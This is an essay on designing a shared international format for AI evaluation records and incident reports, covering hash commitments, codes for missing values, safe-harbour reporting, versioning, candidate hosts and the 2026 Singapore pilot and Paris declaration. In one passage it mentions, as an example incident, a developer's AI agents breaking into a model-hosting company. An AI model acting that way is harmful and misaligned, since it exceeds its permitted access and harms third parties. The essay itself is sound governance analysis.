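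1. Country A puts the attack text, the transcripts and a long random number in a file, and publishes the file's hash in the core.
2. Months later, Country B gets permission to see the annex.
3. It hashes the file it receives and compares the result with the core.

If the hashes match, the file is the same one Country A had when it published the core. The random number keeps others from working out the file's contents by testing guesses against the hash, as in a developer's commitment to secret weights.

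The hash proves very little until somebody opens the annex, since anyone can publish a random string and call it a hash. Country B should also keep its own dated copy of the core, because otherwise Country A could replace the annex and the hash together. Even if the hash matches, the contents may be false.

Hashing each of the 500 transcripts separately would be better than hashing the whole file. Country B could then choose 30 at random and check whether Country A had scored them correctly, without seeing the other 470. If 50 of the 500 scores were wrong, Country B would have about a 4% chance of missing all of them.

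### What a blank means

Readers of redacted records may guess wrongly about what is missing. Suppose an institute tests 20 models for knowledge of chemical weapons and withholds the five highest scores, all above its danger threshold. A reader who ignores the blanks sees 15 models, none of them dangerous, while one who knows that five scores were withheld can only say that between 0 and 25% of the 20 models are above the threshold. If the blanks instead meant that nobody had tested those models, the right response would be to test them.

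HL7, a standards body for health records, dealt with this problem long ago, because a doctor needs to know whether a blank means that a test came back normal or that nobody did it. Its FHIR standard has a controlled vocabulary of reasons for a missing value. Several would work for AI records almost unchanged:

| HL7 code | Example in an AI record | What the receiver can do |
|---|---|---|
| masked | The institute has the score but won't release it | Ask for access |
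| not-performed | Nobody ran this test | Run it |
| not-applicable | An image test, for a model that reads only text | Nothing |
| unknown | The temperature of an old run | Treat the score with caution |
| asked-declined | The developer wouldn't name the fallback model | Ask the developer through another authority |
| temp-unknown | People are still checking the judge's verdicts | Come back later |
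| error | The scoring program crashed | Rescore the saved answers |

With these codes, the converter that writes 0 when an lm-eval score is missing could write "error" or "unknown" instead, so readers wouldn't mistake a crash for a wrong answer.

Marking a score "masked" can give away the secret, and an older HL7 vocabulary includes a warning about this for its equivalent code. If an institute masks only alarming scores, everyone will soon read "masked" as "alarming". The institute can avoid this by deciding in advance to mask all chemical weapons scores, good and bad. Other countries then lose the reassuring results too, which matters if they were planning to use one of the safer models.

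### Candid reports and lawsuits

Companies also withhold facts to protect themselves. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report may describe what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Other developers need this information to prevent similar incidents, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use it to show that the company was careless.

Aviation has the best-known method for sharing sensitive records. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines.

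The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976, reports have gone to NASA instead, which has no power to punish anyone. NASA removes the names and publishes many of the reports. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the case involves a crash or a crime.

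NASA has received over two million reports, which is good evidence that people will describe their mistakes if they feel safe. It's weaker evidence that the scheme prevents crashes, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. NASA also warns that the reports can't show how often a problem occurs, since nobody knows how many cases go unreported.

Some researchers want similar protection for AI developers. GovAI recommends pilot schemes with a "safe harbor", a legal promise not to use a report against the company that files it. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part. It also suggests that developers who join a voluntary scheme pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they report in good faith.

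The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) leans the other way. The framework it reviews uses liability for severe harms as a backstop, "with no blanket safe harbor". Under that framework, the government can't block a release and a developer may go ahead if the official tests run late, so it relies heavily on the threat of lawsuits.

The same paper counts roughly five frontier labs, and that small number is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy NASA's anonymous reporting. A report from an unnamed pilot could have come from any of several hundred thousand people, but a report that "a developer's agents broke into a company that hosts models" would identify OpenAI at once.

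Supporters of public disclosure can also cite events in October 2026. According to Hoefer, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and other episodes, a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately. Within days it had put an official in charge of designing a reporting process. The government was probably already working on the subject, but publicity seems to have sped up that work.

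Confidential channels can also be hard to judge from outside. Developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities with one another through the Frontier Model Forum. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) found it unclear how they use the agreement. GovAI notes that EU rules don't require developers to share the lessons of an incident across the industry, so a confidential report might help only the authority that receives it.

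Much of the disagreement comes from expecting one report to serve several purposes. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) wants to keep information sharing, incident reporting and incident response separate. In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, Healey (2026) argues that a report's purpose should determine its fields and deadline. He cites the US government's count of 22 federal agencies that require cyber incident reports, only three of which accept another agency's form.

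In US aviation, NASA takes confidential reports of near misses, while a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes and publishes its findings. The law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, but victims can still sue and use other evidence. An AI scheme could likewise publish what happened, when and to whom, and protect the company's analysis of its own mistakes. Courts should still have access to the original logs. Otherwise, a company could protect damaging evidence by attaching it to a report.

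Safe harbour protection may end at the border, because a safe harbour in Country A doesn't bind a prosecutor in Country B. Article 78 also leaves intact duties to provide information under member states' criminal law. A TLP label doesn't help much either, because it limits who may see a report, not what they may use it for. The record therefore needs a separate field for permitted uses, such as "prevention only", and Country B should say before it receives the annex whether its law lets it comply with that restriction.

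## Who would maintain a common format

Institutes that publish a format will soon want to change it. For example, the first edition might have a fixed list of permitted uses for a restricted annex, and a year later one country might want to add "procurement decisions". Someone would then have to write the definition, warn everyone whose software doesn't support the new value, and decide what happens to old records.

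### What a new version can break

Software engineers usually give a version three numbers, such as 1.4.2. By the most common convention, a change in the first number warns that old software may fail. The second marks additions that should break nothing, and the third marks repairs. Some changes look more harmless than they are:

| Change | New software reads an old record | Old software reads a new record |
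|---|---|---|
| Add an optional field | Works | Works, if the software skips fields it doesn't know |
| Add a value to a fixed list | Works | May reject the record |
| Make an optional field compulsory | May reject the record | Works |
| Write scores as 60 instead of 0.60 | Misreads the score | Misreads the score |

The change of units is the worst of these because the software may give no error message. The safe rule is to add a field with a new name and never change what an existing field means.

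*Every Eval Ever* was at version 0.2.2 in May 2026. By the same convention, a version that starts with 0 may still change at any time. Batzner and colleagues let the maintainers add harmless optional fields as needed. For changes that could break something, a contributor describes the problem publicly, others discuss it, and the maintainers decide by consensus. If they can't agree, the majority decides and the objections are kept in the change log. Governments would need a similar way to overrule a single member, or they could get stuck with a bad rule, as the Prüm countries did with their six loci.

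Contributors can check a record on their own computers before they submit it, and a bot can check it again afterwards. The bot looks for missing files and invalid values, and warns about likely duplicates without rejecting them.

A maintainer could also test whether the receiving software interprets records correctly. Each institute would load twenty invented records and answer questions about them, such as which of two models did better. One record would use a metric where lower is better, and another would have a masked score. Software that counted the masked score as zero would give a wrong answer, even though the file is valid.

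### Corrections and retractions

Nobody may edit an accepted record in *Every Eval Ever*, because others may already have based an analysis on it. A contributor who finds a mistake adds a new record, and the two records link to each other. If the underlying data were faulty, the old record gets a "retracted" flag and a short reason, but stays in the collection.

Suppose Country A's staff read the rest of the transcripts from run 204 and find eight deletions that the judge missed. The new record might include this:

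```json
{
  "evaluation": "country-a/run-204-b",
  "preceded_by": "country-a/run-204",
  "reason": "people found 8 deletions that the judge missed",
  "result": { "failures": 12, "runs": 200 }
}
```

The failure rate rises from 2% to 6%.

One small flaw in the rules is that linking an old record to its replacement requires adding a "superseded_by" line to the old record, which changes its hash. An institute that saved the original hash may then suspect tampering. Also, a recipient that asks a server only for new records will receive a correction but could miss a retraction, which is just a flag on an old record. A separate, dated list of changes would solve both problems.

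Batzner and colleagues call these rules a proposal, because nobody had yet disputed a contribution when they wrote them. Maintainers can mark a record as disputed, but they won't decide which of two sound test runs is correct. Most of the collection comes from published scores, so there has been little to dispute. A developer would have much more reason to object if a government described its model as dangerous. The safest rule would let only the issuing institute correct or retract a record, and let the developer attach an objection.

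### Translations and labels

A controlled vocabulary has to work in several languages. The German word *Sicherheit* means both "safety" and "security", so a German form could offer the same word twice. French has two words, but people in aviation use *sécurité* for safety and *sûreté* for security, while the nuclear industry uses *sûreté* for safety. The file should hold a code that is the same in every language, and each translation should explain the code in a full sentence. To test a translation, one group can classify a set of events using the English definitions while another classifies the same events using the French ones. If they disagree much more than two English-speaking groups do, the translation probably needs work.

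Labels such as "country-a/run-204" need a registry, a list of who owns each prefix. Maintaining it is a small job, but it has to continue through reorganisations. The American centre has had three names and the Network two. A prefix based on the centre's initials would already be out of date, while "us-1" would still be valid. The registry also needs a fallback for developers who ignore the scheme. For an open model, an institute could assign a label itself and attach the hashes of the files.

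### The candidate hosts

*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) divides this work by assigning rule-making to governments and multilateral organisations, standards and compliance-checking procedures to standards bodies, tool-building to researchers and industry, and certification to developers and auditors. Agarwal, who works at India's Department of Telecommunications, and Nene found that incident reporting in most countries lacked legal duties, standard categories and certification. The EU and some American states have since added legal duties, but the other gaps remain.

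| Host | Members | Who pays | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Mostly wealthy democracies, without China, Singapore or Kenya | Member governments | Incident criteria, news monitor, company reports |
| The Network | Ten members, without China or India | Apparently each member for itself | Joint tests, guidance in prose |
| ISO and IEC | National standards bodies, including those of China and the US | Members, and buyers of standards | Unfinished incident project |
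| ETSI | Companies, governments and others, mostly European | Mainly members | Incident schema with errors |
| ITU, the UN's telecoms agency | Nearly every country, plus companies | Governments and companies | Telecoms standards |

The OECD has done the most on incidents. It also runs the Hiroshima reporting framework, set up at the G7's request, through which organisations voluntarily report how they manage AI risks. In 2026 it simplified the form and combined some free-text questions with tick-boxes, so that readers can count how many organisations report a practice. Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo (2026), in *Inside AI risk management*, count 31 reports from June to September, against 25 in all of 2025. The simpler form may have helped, though the OECD also opened the framework to more kinds of organisation. The OECD can evidently revise a form and keep people using it. But these reports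 cover procedures, which companies are more willing to describe than their failures.

The Network's members would be the main users of an evaluation format, so they should decide what goes into it. But they failed to agree on a report template in San Diego, and the Network doesn't appear to have permanent staff who could run a registry for decades.

ISO's standards usually take about three years to write, and ISO charges for most of them. But it handles frequently changing lists well. For example, a separate agency maintains its currency codes and can add one without waiting for a new edition of the standard. ETSI works faster and its standards are free, but it should have tested its incident schema before publishing it. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC write standards to support the AI Act, which makes them better suited to a European profile than to a worldwide core. The ITU has almost universal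 membership, but testing models for dangerous abilities is far from its usual work.

National standards can contribute to a shared one. India has a schema for a database of AI incidents in telecoms. That schema could become a national profile of the common format, with extra fields such as the phone network affected. India belongs to neither the OECD nor the Network, so it would have no vote if either became the format's host.

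The best arrangement is probably for the Network to decide what an evaluation record contains, the OECD to decide what an incident report contains, and a standards body to publish the parts that have stopped changing. The registry should have several funders, because the CVE programme had only one and came within a day of losing it.

### Singapore's pilot and the Paris declaration

On 28 October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for incident reports. He was speaking at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission, which Norway and Finland hosted. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) describes the plan:

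1. Interested countries agree on a common set of incident categories.
2. They agree on what information to share.
3. They explore how to collect and exchange it securely.
4. They find out what works before anyone considers a wider scheme.

Wong wants the pilot to cover near misses as well as failures that governments and businesses encounter as users, since most of what is known about these models' safety comes from their developers. Participation would be voluntary, and the exchange would respect security and commercial secrets, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

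Users could report failures that a developer missed or kept quiet about. But they seldom know which model version they used, so the pilot would need developers' help to fill in the model label. The pilot might also go better if the countries began by exchanging dates, models and events, which they could do without settling their disagreement about what counts as an incident.

Finland and Norway said afterwards that experts from interested countries would hold talks on AI safety and security. They gave no timetable, and EconoTimes notes that they didn't say anyone had accepted the pilot. By early December, there was still no public sign of a launch.

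Twelve days after Wong's speech, a group of governments and companies signed a declaration in Paris that goes further on evaluations. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agree to publish their non-sensitive findings "in a standardized format" and to create a public repository. The text gives the Network a role in making results comparable, but it names no format and sets no deadline. It is much weaker on incidents, where the signatories only "recognize the value" of aligning their classifications and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak to be effective.

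The list of signatories could also use a version number. The Dutch government's page lists nine governments and nine companies, while Stanciuc, writing the same day, counts six governments and ten companies. Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone appear only on the Dutch list, and the company Sakana AI appears only on Stanciuc's. A reader can't tell whether some signed late or someone made a mistake.

A UN summit on AI safety followed in Barbados on 23 November. According to the Finnish transport ministry, its main message was that AI development should be human-centric and well governed, with benefits that more people share (reported in Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*). This message is too general to define the fields of a common format.

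### Who is missing

Wong's pilot grew out of a September appeal for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists five of the Network's ten members as supporters: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU, through the Commission's president. Four members signed in Paris: Canada, France, Japan and Britain. Only Canada is on both lists, and the United States and South Korea are on neither. If each group designed its own format, most of the Network's members would have helped to write only one of them.

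The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris talks, but his government didn't sign. International documents still draw on American technical work. The Network based its testing guidance on an American draft, and the Paris text mentions "AI control incidents", which is close to the term in the October US guidance.

The US centre's new name still includes "standards", so joint work on a format should fit its mandate. The name also includes "super intelligence", which the centre has so far used simply to mean AI. If it took the term literally, it might lose interest in ordinary systems such as a hospital's diagnostic tool. A larger limit is that the centre relies on voluntary agreements with developers, so it can't promise other countries that American companies will fill in any particular field.

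China is absent from the OECD, the Network, the September list and the Paris declaration. But Chinese companies make many of the most popular open models, which other countries' institutes can download, identify by hash and test without anyone's permission. The institutes can't learn about failures inside China this way, or get the logs.

Governments can share a format without sharing any records, so a Chinese institute could adopt a published one without joining anything. Singapore seems to be looking for this kind of cooperation. At a forum run by a group that promotes ties between Singapore and China, the Singaporean minister Tan Kiat How said that countries needn't regulate AI in the same way to agree on evaluation and incident reporting, and that they should keep talking even when competition is intense (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).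 ISO and the ITU already have Chinese members, which is a good reason to send a finished core to one of them.

### Is it too early to standardise?

The main objection to a common format is that nobody yet knows how to measure AI well, and a standard would entrench today's bad habits. A sensible designer in 2022 would probably have required fields for the temperature and the number of worked examples in the prompt, but some newer reasoning models don't let the user set a temperature. The designer would have had no reason to include a field for how long a model may reason, and might well have left out fields for tools and judge models.

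The OECD argues that countries will find it more expensive to align their systems later. Its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, called coordinated transparency and incident reporting the most critical safety infrastructure to develop now, according to dig.watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. The OECD isn't neutral, since it would be a likely host for a common format, but its argument has merit.

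Part of the cost is crosswalks. If ten institutes each have their own format, they need one for every pair:

10 × 9 / 2 = 45

With a common format, ten institutes need only ten crosswalks, one each. This saving is a weak reason to hurry, though, because the institutes could adopt a common format in 2030 and write the same ten crosswalks then.

A better reason to agree on a format early is that facts nobody records may be lost. Suppose each of the ten institutes receives 300 incident reports a year for three years, and half of the reports don't identify the model version. The institutes will then have 4,500 reports that they can't reliably link to a test, and agreeing on a format later won't recover the version for many of them.

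The objection therefore applies only to some fields. Dates, model labels and the name of whoever ran a test will be useful however the science develops. A compulsory severity scale or a single official measure of "dangerousness" could do damage, because testers would start to design their tests around it. Even an optional field has some of this effect, because people tend to collect what a form has space for.

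A small compulsory core with optional extensions is a reasonable compromise. An institute that needs a new field could define it in its national profile. If several others adopted it with the same definition, the maintainers could make it an optional part of the shared format, and perhaps compulsory years later. *Every Eval Ever* has a simpler version of this, a free-form section called "additional_details" for facts that have no field. But one contributor may write "thinking_budget" and another "max_reasoning_tokens" for the same setting, and a program would treat them as different settings. Somebody has to read these entries regularly and turn the common ones into proper fields.

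### Why anyone would fill in an optional field

The sender does the work of filling in a field, but the reader gets most of the benefit. Batzner and colleagues describe evaluation records as a public good that everybody needs but nobody has enough reason to build alone. They offer co-authorship of papers to large contributors and more visibility to the makers of tests. This works for academics, but a civil servant gets little from co-authorship, and a developer may lose sales by publishing a bad score.

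The easiest solution is to have software fill in the fields. A harness already has the temperature, the token limit and its own code version, so an institute that exports its logs automatically gets those fields without extra work. A person still has to enter the elicitation effort and any human checks of a judge.

Readers can also give developers a reason to fill in a field by how they interpret blanks, through a process economists call unravelling. Suppose three developers know that their testers spent 200, 50 and 2 hours respectively trying to break a model's safeguards. If readers assume that a blank means the average, 84 hours, the developer with 200 will want to fill in the field. A blank must then mean either 50 or 2 hours, which average 26, so the developer with 50 fills it in as well. Readers can then conclude that the remaining blank means 2 hours.

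Holding a blank field against the sender works only if senders know the answer, can't easily lie and lose nothing else by disclosing it. Many of the blanks in *Every Eval Ever* exist because a contributor copied a score from a page that didn't give settings such as temperature, and suspicion can't make contributors report what they never knew. The format therefore has to separate "unknown" from "asked-declined" before readers can fairly hold a blank against anyone.

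Governments also buy AI models, so a ministry could refuse to buy one unless its developer supplies a permanent model label, a dated list of aliases and details of the safeguards in use. Developers would then have a commercial reason to supply facts that institutes could only request. A small country might not have enough buying power to insist, but several countries that put the same fields in their contracts probably would.
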